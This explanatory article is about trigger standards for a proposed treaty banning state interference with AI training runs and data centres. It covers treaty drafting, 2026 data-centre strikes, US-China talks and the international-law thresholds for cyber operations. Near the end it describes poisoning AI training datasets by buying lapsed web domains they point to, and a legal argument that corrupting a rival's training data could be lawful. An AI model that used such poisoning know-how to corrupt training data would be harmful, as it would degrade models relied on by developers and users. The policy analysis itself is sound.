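# Trigger standards for banning interference with AI training and compute in an international treaty

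## What a ban on interference is and why it needs a trigger

A ban on interference is a proposed treaty provision under which states promise not to interfere with each other's artificial intelligence (AI) projects. Interference here means an act by or for one state that stops, slows, corrupts or gains unauthorised access to another state's AI training or computing hardware. Bombing a data centre and secretly copying a partly trained model from a server would both count. No AI treaty in force contains such a ban. The idea appears in draft treaties and in writing on deterrence, sometimes alongside a provision that would let states interfere to stop a project that is building an AI system the treaty forbids.

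Both provisions need a trigger, which is the fact or finding that makes an act a breach of the treaty or makes a response to it lawful.

### Training runs and the machines behind them

A training run is the sustained computation that produces or further trains an AI model. The model begins as a very large set of more or less random numbers, called weights. The computers feed it a batch of text, images or practice tasks, measure how far its output falls short of what the developers want, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They often repeat this hundreds of thousands of times or more. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

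Running 100,000 AI chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each would take roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips and their cooling would draw something like 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A large AI data centre is the building or campus that houses such chips, the network that joins them, and the power and cooling plant. "Compute" usually refers to all of this, and also to the amount of calculation it performs. The chips in a training run work in sync and constantly exchange results, so a fault in a small part of the system can hold up the rest.

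A rival state could have several reasons to disrupt a training run, most obviously fear of losing the AI race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If a government believes that, and believes its rival is a few months ahead, disabling the rival's main data centre for half a year looks valuable. Some strategists would base deterrence on the threat of doing so. A state might also want to steal the model, which requires access but no damage. Or it might think the project endangers everyone. ABC News reported that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at 10 per cent, though the analysts it interviewed disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is.

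Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. A state that wrecks a competitor's training run to protect its own lead can always say it acted to protect humanity, and may half believe it. Data centres have also been attacked in wartime, for reasons that may have nothing to do with training runs. A treaty whose trigger depends on why a state acted would therefore be very hard to apply.

### The ban and the exception

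The ban's trigger determines which acts of interference are breaches, while the trigger in the exception determines when a state may interfere with a forbidden project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, calls this permitted interference "protective action" in its draft agreement.

Different parties hold the evidence needed to apply the ban and the exception. Applying the ban requires finding out what someone did to the victim's machines, and the victim has the access logs and damaged hardware, along with every reason to produce them. The exception depends on what the target was building, which the target knows best but has every reason to hide if the project really is forbidden. A trigger that works well in the ban may therefore work badly in the exception.

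A loose exception can also empty a strict ban. Suppose a treaty has two articles:

> Article 1. No Party shall enter, disable or alter another Party's AI training systems without that Party's consent.
>
> Article 2. Nothing in Article 1 prevents a Party from acting against a project that it considers dangerous.

Suppose State A breaks into State B's data centre and corrupts a training run. B publishes the logs and proves beyond doubt that A did it. A replies that it considered the project dangerous, which the treaty accepts as grounds for interference. That may be true, and nobody can show otherwise, so A has complied with the treaty. The ban in Article 1 is about as strict as a drafter can make it, yet it has not restrained A at all, and B may do the same to A the following week.

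The obvious fix is to tighten Article 2, for instance by allowing action only against a training run that is above a stated size and that inspectors have confirmed exists. But Article 1 would then fully protect a dangerous project that stays just under that size or keeps the inspectors out, and a state that wanted to stop it would have to break the treaty.

### Four kinds of trigger

The sentences in the table are invented, to show how each kind of trigger might read in a treaty.

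| Trigger | What brings it into operation | Sample treaty language |
|---|---|---|
| First-step | A listed, observable act occurs, whatever its motive or effect | "A Party breaches this Article when it enters another Party's registered training systems without consent." |
| Effects-based | Specified damage or loss of function has occurred | "A Party breaches this Article when its act puts a registered data centre out of service for more than 24 hours." |
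| Threat-based | Evidence shows that an activity poses a sufficiently serious or imminent danger | "A Party may disable a training run when credible evidence shows that the run poses an imminent danger to human control of AI." |
| Discretionary | A named state or body decides that it is met, with no fixed test | "The Council may authorise interference with any project when it judges this necessary." |

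Two of the samples belong to a ban and two to an exception, but any of the four could be used in either. An exception with a first-step trigger might allow interference with any undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP, without anyone having to show that the run was dangerous. A ban with a threat-based trigger might forbid a state from planting software in a rival's power supply if the software creates a serious danger of a shutdown, even if nobody activates it.

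The proposals grouped under these labels often use other terms, such as "red line", "threshold", "imminence" or "national security". Many clauses also combine more than one type of trigger. For example, if a council may act only on credible evidence of danger, the trigger is both discretionary and threat-based, and how the clause works in practice depends on whether anyone can overrule the council's judgment of the evidence.

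A trigger is of little use unless somebody can notice that the triggering fact has occurred. Under the ban, the victim must also be able to establish which state, if any, was responsible, a problem known as attribution. Some harm is also latent, meaning that the damage or exposure already exists but has not yet produced an observable effect. For example, when a model is copied and stolen, the owner's copy still works exactly as before, so the thief has not breached the effects-based sample above.

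### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, gives a general account of the choice between fixed and open legal tests. Kaplow distinguishes them by when the law is given its content. A rule sets the content before people act, as when a law bans driving faster than 55 miles an hour. If the law instead bans driving at an "excessive speed", it is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

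A rule also takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to investigate in advance which conduct is harmful. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to guess how a court will read it, and the court has to decide case by case. Kaplow concluded that rules are better for conduct that happens often, since one investigation then serves thousands of cases, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

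This gives some support for treating the ban and the exception differently in an AI treaty. Attempts to break into AI companies' networks are common and similar, so a detailed rule about them would be used often. States would rarely have to decide whether to destroy another state's forbidden project, and each case could be different. On cost alone, that favours a standard in the exception.

However, the argument is seriously difficult to apply to treaties, because Kaplow was writing about legal systems in which a court eventually decides what a standard leaves open. There may be no such court for disputes between states. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and a treaty can easily leave that consent out. Each government then decides for itself what the standard means, which brings a threat-based trigger closer to a discretionary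 one.

Under Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards, first-step triggers are rules and discretionary triggers are the most open kind of standard, but effects-based and threat-based triggers can be either. For example, "out of service for more than 24 hours" is a rule about effects, while "serious damage" is a standard. A treaty could also make a threat-based trigger a rule by counting every training run above a certain size as a threat.

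Any trigger can cover harmless acts or miss harmful ones. The first-step sample, which forbids entry into registered training systems without consent, does both. It covers a state-employed security researcher who logs in by mistake and leaves at once, but misses an attack on a nearby electrical substation that stops the training run without anyone entering the system. Kaplow argues that such errors come from simplicity. Drafters can add as many conditions to a rule as they like, and people who call rules crude have often compared a simple rule with a complex standard. A longer list of forbidden acts would cover the substation attack but take longer to negotiate.

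Even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mostly false findings if real breaches are rare. Suppose, with made-up figures, that investigators examine 1,000 suspicious events a year and that 10 of them are sabotage by a state. A trigger that flags all 10, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, produces about 60 findings, roughly 50 of them false. Under the ban, a false finding leads to a wrongful accusation, which harms relations but can be withdrawn. The same error rate in an exception to the ban would permit attacks on lawful data centres.

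How much certainty the exception should demand depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that a project is a real danger. Let *M* be the cost of leaving a dangerous project alone, and *F* the cost of attacking a harmless one, including the risk that the victim retaliates. If interference would reliably stop the project, then on expected cost it makes sense when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

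*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the evidence has to make danger more likely than not. If missing a dangerous project is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent probability of danger is enough, and if it is 999 times as bad, one in a thousand is enough. Much of the disagreement over triggers is probably about *M*, the harm from missing a dangerous project. Someone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone will accept a trigger that operates on weak evidence, while someone who finds that prospect fanciful will see the same clause as a licence to bomb competitors. Careful drafting won't settle this disagreement, but it can make the required level of certainty explicit.

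### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not agreed to ban interference with AI training or compute. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents, which some people have likened to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The two leaders accepted no binding limits on training or compute. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan,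 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Even this modest channel lacks a clear trigger because, as Stan pointed out, the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, which would presumably leave each government to judge what threatens its security. Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted to replace this standard with a rule, in Kaplow's terms. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account (Yuyuan Tantian) linked to Chinese state television, reported that people close to the Chinese side hoped to use the November round to agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control over a model. They also hoped to agree on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should follow if it fails to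 report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. The US and China had held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November, US secretary of state Marco Rubio said there were conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, had a caption that still listed the next round as set for that month.

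Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

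Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reported the most specific result the next day, saying both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had explained how this would work as of 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In any case, the understanding would do little to protect a data centre. It concerns who decides to attack, so a human officer who orders the sabotage of a training run has complied with it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

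## Ways to disrupt a training run or its computers

A ban on interference has to specify what it protects. A developer needs a working data centre, training data, the model's weights, staff who can keep everything running and a supply of new chips. A rival could attack any of these, and the attacks differ greatly in how soon the victim notices and whether anyone can repair the damage.

The loss from a stoppage depends mostly on whether the machines survive it. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume training after a fault. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips working for 60 days, if the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a power failure loses at most one hour of computation out of 1,440, or about 0.07 per cent, plus the length of the outage. If a fire instead destroys half the chips on day 30, the remaining work takes 60 days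 instead of 30, assuming the surviving chips can still work together. If the fire also destroys the only checkpoints, the developer has to start again.

| Target | Effect on a run | How soon it shows | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The run slows, or ends if too few chips remain | At once if chips fail outright, later if they only make errors | Only by replacing them, which can take months or years |
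| Building | A fire or collapse stops everything inside | At once | Repairs take months, and some sites are total losses |
| Power and cooling | The run pauses or slows | Within seconds or minutes | Usually, once supply returns |
| Networks | Chips can't exchange results, so the run stalls; a cut cable outside the site may matter much less | Within seconds or minutes | Usually, by repair or rerouting |
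| Training data | Deletion delays the run; alteration can change what the model learns | Deletion shows quickly, alteration perhaps only after training | Backups replace deleted data; altered data may mean retraining |
| Model weights | Deletion sets the run back to the last copy; theft doesn't affect it | Deletion shows at once, theft perhaps never | Backups restore lost weights, but nobody can recall a stolen copy |
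| Staff | Decisions and repairs slow down | Over days or months | Partly, by hiring |
| Supply chains | The current run continues, but the next one is smaller or later | Over months or years | Supplies can resume, but the lost time is gone |

A clause that mentions only "data centres" would protect the chips and the building fairly well but would barely protect the staff and supply chains. A clause that covered everything in the table would stop a state from slowing a rival's project by arresting its engineers at an airport or by offering them better jobs, and few governments would sign a treaty that forbade both.

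### The attacks of 2026

Physical attacks on data centres became common in 2026. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October. Most were part of two wars.

In early March, in the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones or only in Bahrain (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Cloud companies store copies in separate zones so that one failure doesn't lose everything, but the damage in Bahrain affected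 several zones and exceeded what this design can withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026).

Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July and gave two reasons. One was that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The other was retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. CNN also reported that the United States had attacked an Iranian data centre.

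Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecoms in mid-September, by the Institute for the Study of War's dating in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). The damage varied widely:

- On 23 September a drone attack on Kyiv disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households. One provider restored most of its customers' service within about two hours, as Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, reported.
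- On 25 September a strike damaged a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. A strike the next day shut down another company's centre and interrupted several television channels (Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026)).
- On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup centre beyond restoring, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

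Russia struck five Ukrainian data centres in October, according to Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026). Russia's defence ministry said the centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces", and then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox". Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called them critical civilian infrastructure.

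Ukraine's October strikes come closest to what a ban on interference would address, because they hit computers that Russian companies use to train AI models. Drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. They then hit a site of Sberbank, the country's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI, at Balakovo on 14 October, and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October (Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026)). KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* described the strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's AI development, but Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on its own data sites, a reason that would have covered any Russian data centre.

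The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that all three were out of service indefinitely. In the article, four computing specialists said they were convinced the damage was serious and thought soot had probably reached the electronics even where flames had not. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the chips could take years. This is expert inference, since Yandex did not disclose the machines' condition.

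Yandex's ordinary cloud services recovered much faster. The sites hit in October held about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, but most services were back by 11 November, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), which also says full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had restored about 97 per cent of the affected customer data and permanently lost the rest. A company can move a payment system to spare servers elsewhere, but it can't move a large training run if it has no other supercomputer.

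The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* judged that the strikes had minimal effect on the global AI race. Yandex's best machine ranked 101st in the world. Sberbank reported no disruption at Balakovo, where Russian state media had said in 2024 that the country's biggest supercomputer would be housed. That supercomputer is not due to start work until 2027, so a clause that protected only training runs in progress would not have covered it.

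Data centres may also be at risk outside open war. CEOBS noted reports of an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius on 18 October and claims that Russia had commissioned it, although satellite internet equipment was the more likely target. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects data centres to become targets in conflicts short of war, where a peacetime treaty would matter most.

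### Buildings with more than one use

Two of the Yandex sites combined everyday cloud services with AI computing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Amazon has part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and also serves ordinary businesses. "They don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN. A single building could therefore hold a hospital's records, an army's intelligence files and a training run. A drafter has to decide whether to protect the building or the run, and the wording might look like one of these invented clauses:

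A treaty could define the banned interference by place ("No Party shall attack, enter or disable a registered data centre of another Party") or by activity ("No Party shall stop, slow or corrupt another Party's training run").

The place version is easier to apply. If Russia had registered its sites and both states had been parties, every October strike on them would have been a breach, whatever the computers were doing. But the clause would also protect military systems in the same building, which gives a state a reason to put them there and its enemies a reason to ignore the clause. Like the earlier sample ban on entering registered systems, it also wouldn't cover an attack on the power supply, which at Balakovo comes from a nearby nuclear plant.

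An activity clause would also cover the power supply, but someone would have to show that a run was in progress. The owner knows, but may not want to tell a rival what it was training and when. The attacker can reply that it was aiming at military servers in the same building and didn't know about the run. The clause might also fail to cover the Kaluga strike, because Yandex's supercomputers were elsewhere.

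A treaty could use both tests, but its scope would then depend heavily on whether they are joined by "and" or "or". If a breach requires both a registered site and a run in progress, the ban doesn't cover an attack on an unregistered site or on a registered site between runs. If either is enough, the ban covers a strike on a registered building that holds only shopping records. That may be acceptable in peacetime, when states have little legitimate reason to strike such buildings, but they would probably resist it in wartime.

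Another option is to protect only sites from which the owner has removed military work. Inspectors would have to check this, and cloud companies would have to separate military customers from others they now serve with the same equipment. Google, Microsoft and Oracle are part of the same Pentagon project as Amazon. Even with complete separation, the model being trained may itself be meant for military use, and an enemy could then truthfully call the run a military activity.

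### Export controls and other boundary cases

States can also slow a rival's AI work without attacking anything. On 29 September, nine days before the first Yandex strike, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, called the difficulty of buying modern graphics chips the biggest reason Russia lags behind the US and China in AI, according to KSL. Western export controls and sanctions largely explain that difficulty. These measures would count as interference if the term covered any act that slows another state's training.

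Russia could make a reasonable case for that reading. The controls are deliberate, have a large effect, and reach beyond the states that impose them. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told Reuters that importers must find a seller who "is not afraid of sanctions". The exporting states could reply that a state has no general duty to sell its products to a rival, unless it has promised to in another agreement. Export controls bind the exporter's own companies and damage nothing that the buyer already has. They may also be useful to an AI treaty, since withholding chips is one of the few peaceful ways to pressure a state that refuses to join.

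Chip seizures are harder to classify. Customs officers who confiscate smuggled chips at their own port are enforcing an export rule, but the buyer may have paid for the chips and regard them as stolen. The buyer has a much stronger complaint if a foreign navy takes the same shipment in international waters. A host government can also seize a whole data centre. An August decree by Vladimir Putin lets the Russian state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. If a government used such a power on a foreign company's data centre, the company's home state would probably call it interference, while the host would call it regulation of a building on its own soil.

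Cutting power through policy can have the same effect on a training run as sabotaging a substation. A state might stop exporting electricity to a neighbour or ration it at home during a cold winter, and grid operators short of power have to cut off some customers. One sensible test is whether other large users lose power too. If only a foreign AI company does, the shortage looks like a pretext. But a government could pass this test by also cutting off a few factories.

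Remote disabling is the closest of the four to sabotage, because it acts on chips that are already in the buyer's building. A manufacturer could design chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence, or that work only in approved places. The manufacturer's government could then stop a training run, just as a break-in could, by ordering the company to let the licences lapse. The government could answer that the buyer accepted this condition at the sale, but that is a fair point only if the seller disclosed it. Withdrawing support for the software used to program the chips would act more slowly, leaving them working at first but less useful over time. Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin considered Nvidia's monopoly on CUDA, the standard software platform for programming AI chips, an even greater problem than buying the hardware.

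A treaty could define interference as acts, without consent, on equipment and software that the other state or its companies already hold. This would prohibit a hidden off switch but still allow a state to refuse to sell chips. Smuggled or confiscated shipments would need a separate rule, as would electricity, which the buyer never holds in advance. The larger difficulty is political. A state that relies on imported chips would be promising not to interfere with its rival's data centres while the rival could still cut off chip supplies to its own. It would probably want a guaranteed supply of chips in return.

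## What international law already forbids

The UN Charter and customary international law (rules that arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it) already forbid some ways of disrupting another state's training runs. An act can cross three thresholds, from highest to lowest: the use of force, prohibited intervention and the violation of sovereignty. Governments broadly agree on the use-of-force threshold but disagree sharply about the sovereignty threshold, the only one that most break-ins at AI companies could reach.

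### Use of force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The accepted exceptions are force used with the territorial state's consent, force authorised by the Security Council, and self-defence under Article 51 if an armed attack occurs. The United Kingdom also claims a right to use force to avert an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe, which its then attorney general, Jeremy Wright, reaffirmed in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018). A government that bombed a rival's AI project to save humanity might try to use this argument, but few other states accept it even for mass atrocities.

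A missile strike on a data centre in peacetime is plainly a use of force. Cyber operations are harder to classify, and most governments compare their effects with those of ordinary weapons. The United States asks whether the operation causes the kind of damage that a bomb or missile would, according to *National position of the United States of America (2021)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre that collects such statements. Code that overheated thousands of chips until they failed would probably meet this test. Code that wiped every copy of the weights on day 59 of the 60-day run described earlier probably wouldn't, although the developer would lose nearly all the work.

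Other governments define the use of force more broadly. The African Union, which has 55 member states, thinks that permanently disabling critical infrastructure or civilian objects may also count, according to CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. France doesn't always require physical damage. CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* lists penetrating military systems to compromise French defences as a possible use of force. Under France's position, a break-in at a data centre where the army trains its own model might be a use of force, but the same break-in at a commercial developer probably would not.

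France and the AU reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and the victim of a lesser use of force may not respond with force. The American statement treats any use of force as an armed attack, which would allow a forcible response to lesser uses too. This difference could matter for AI, because a data centre contains expensive equipment and few people. Destroying 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each would cause a $3 billion loss, possibly without killing anyone. France counts "considerable physical or economic damage" as a possible armed attack, so it might treat the loss as one. But France noted in 2019 that no state had yet described a cyberattack on itself as an armed attack.

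In wartime, international humanitarian law determines which targets are lawful. Australia summarised the main rules in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021). Armies may attack only military objectives, and they may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules have no separate category for AI training. The lawfulness of the strikes on Yandex therefore depends on what its computers contributed to Russia's war effort and on the expected harm to civilians, regardless of whether a training run was in progress.

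### Prohibited intervention

A state can also break international law without using force, by coercing another state on a matter that state is free to decide. The International Court of Justice gave the standard account of this rule in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. To breach the rule, an act must concern a matter such as a state's economic system or foreign policy, and it must be coercive, not merely hostile.

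Each state is presumably free at present to decide whether to train advanced AI. A state that promised in a treaty not to train models above a certain size would give up some of that freedom.

Coercion is harder to define. On a narrow reading, it requires one state to force another into a specific act or omission. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech as the UK's attorney general, Braverman argued for a wider reading, under which depriving a state of control over a matter it is entitled to decide freely can be enough, even if nobody can identify a particular decision the attacker forced on it. Her examples include cyber operations that stop power stations or cut the electricity to homes and hospitals. An attack that blacked out a city to halt a nearby training run would probably qualify.

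Suppose that State A corrupts State B's training runs and announces that it will continue until B shuts down its AI programme. That is coercion on either reading. Now suppose that A does the same damage in secret, to stay ahead. B makes the same decisions as before but gets worse models, so this isn't coercion on the narrow reading. It might be on Braverman's, but she discussed only four sectors (energy, medical care, economic stability and elections), and AI development isn't one of them.

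### Violation of sovereignty

Most break-ins neither destroy anything nor force a decision on anyone. Whether they are unlawful depends on the rule against violating another state's sovereignty, and governments disagree about what that rule covers and even whether it exists. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts the rule. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, an article by the manual's project director and a co-author, calls it "the most significant red line" between lawful and wrongful conduct.

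There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether a cyber operation that coerces no one can still violate a state's sovereignty. Japan pointed out in the United Nations compendium that, in the Nicaragua judgment, the court found that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and had separately violated its sovereignty by directing or authorising flights over its territory. If flying over a country without permission is unlawful even when it coerces no one, running a program on computers there without permission might be too. The UK replies that a general principle of sovereignty isn't enough to establish a specific ban on cyber operations. The United States adds that the internet's design makes some encroachment across borders hard to avoid.

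In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) sorts governments into three camps by how they balance protecting their own networks against being free to operate in others'.

**Access.** France and the AU treat any unauthorised access by a foreign state as a breach, and Iran has taken a similar view, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*. This is a first-step trigger. It suits states that are often targeted by hackers and do little hacking themselves. The AU argued that requiring a minimum level of harm would in practice serve the most powerful states, since they have the skill to operate just below it. Austria extends the access rule to industrial espionage, which would presumably cover theft from an AI company.

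Under the Tallinn Manual, and in the view of most Western states, whether a cyber operation violates sovereignty depends on whether it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed the manual's approach. Kurosaki also puts Japan in this group, although Japan's own statement gives damage and loss of functionality only as examples of a possible violation and doesn't say that anything less is lawful. This effects-based test protects states from some operations while leaving them free to conduct others. Japan, for instance, has authorised its authorities to enter and neutralise attackers' systems remotely.

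The UK and the United States decline to commit to the access rule. Wright said in 2018 that there was "no such rule" in current international law. The American position is vaguer, holding that remote operations on computers in another country aren't unlawful in themselves but may be "in certain circumstances". That position has changed little since 2016, when a State Department legal adviser made the same point, according to *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024). Both governments have large intelligence agencies that break into foreign networks, and an access rule would make much of that work unlawful.

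Kurosaki argues that AI has greatly increased the disadvantages of the latitude position. The United States put export controls on the weights of advanced models but withdrew them in May 2025. In June 2026, a US executive order made the cyber defence of AI systems a priority. The UK calls its AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset. Yet neither government can readily say which rule of international law a foreign agency breaks when it copies a model, since copying does not damage the computers or compel a decision.

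Kurosaki also thinks that customary law is moving towards the access rule, but this is less convincing. Customary law depends on what states do as well as what they say, and states constantly break into each other's networks. Kurosaki answers with another point from the Nicaragua judgment, that a state weakens a rule by claiming a right to break it, but not by breaking it and denying having done so. This answers the objection fairly well for China and Russia, which invoke sovereignty and deny the intrusions that others blame on them. But the UK openly says that no such rule exists, and the United States says that remote access isn't unlawful in itself. By Kurosaki's own test, these two governments are weakening the rule, or stopping it from forming.

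### The argument that sabotage can be lawful

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to train AI. They summarised their answer in a Lieber Institute post, *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, based on a 2024 book chapter.

They thought it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States couldn't justify sabotaging it as self-defence. In most cases the development isn't a prohibited intervention either, which removes another possible justification. The sabotage would therefore have to be lawful in its own right.

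Corn and Jensen thought that sabotaging Chinese AI by corrupting data could be lawful. In their view, corrupting data is unlikely to cause the kind of destruction that makes an operation a use of force. They noted that no state had called even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, a use of force, although many commentators think it was. They argued that whether the sabotage is a prohibited intervention depends on its intended outcome. An operation meant to dictate China's decisions might be coercive, but a carefully limited one might not be. They compared sabotage with espionage and found no rule that makes either unlawful in itself. They said they were not advocating such operations.

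This is a plausible account of the two higher thresholds. However, Corn and Jensen's post doesn't examine whether the sabotage would violate China's sovereignty, and its conclusion depends heavily on the answer. Under the access rule, a state breaks the law by entering a Chinese server to alter training data, however carefully it limits the damage. Under the effects rule, the answer depends on whether corrupted data amounts to a loss of functionality, which is arguable. Only the latitude position strongly supports the conclusion, and even the United States leaves room for unspecified exceptions.

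The access rule has its own gap, because a saboteur doesn't always need access. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. The attacker would buy lapsed web addresses that the datasets still pointed to, then change the content there without breaking into anything. The AU's ban on unauthorised access doesn't obviously cover this. France's wording might, since it also covers effects that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means.

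Any government tempted by Corn and Jensen's conclusion also faces a practical difficulty, because if the United States may lawfully corrupt Chinese training data, China may lawfully corrupt the data of American companies.

### What the victim may do

The threshold matters because it determines how the victim may respond. A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful. A valid countermeasure is not wrongful under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which are not a treaty but which governments often rely on. If State A has broken into State B's training systems and stayed there, B might suspend a trade agreement with A or disable the server A is using.

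The conditions are fairly strict:

- There must be an earlier breach, and the victim must direct its response only at the state responsible.
- The response can't involve force, and it must be commensurate with the injury, as the same articles require.
- Its purpose must be to make the other state stop or repair the harm. Punishment isn't a lawful purpose, and the victim has to suspend the response once the breach has ended.
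- The victim should normally call on the other state to stop first. The United States and France make exceptions for urgent cases, and the UK doesn't accept that it must always give notice when it answers a covert intrusion.

A countermeasure needn't be of the same kind as the original act, so a state can answer a computer break-in with a trade measure.

Without a breach, the victim has only retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. Braverman stressed that these are always available. They can be painful, but they don't recover a stolen model. A state might also plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act in the face of a grave and imminent peril, but this plea is narrow and contested.

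| What the act amounts to | Strongest response open to the victim |
|---|---|
| Armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |
| Lesser use of force | Countermeasures without force, though the American view appears to allow force |
| Prohibited intervention | Countermeasures without force |
| Violation of sovereignty | Countermeasures without force, if the rule exists |
| No breach | Retorsion |

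The latitude camp is probably a little better off than the table suggests. If breaking into a foreign network isn't unlawful in itself, the UK can respond to an intrusion with one of its own without needing the law of countermeasures to excuse it. But it loses the right to go further, for example by suspending a treaty, and it has no agreed legal finding around which allies could organise a joint response.

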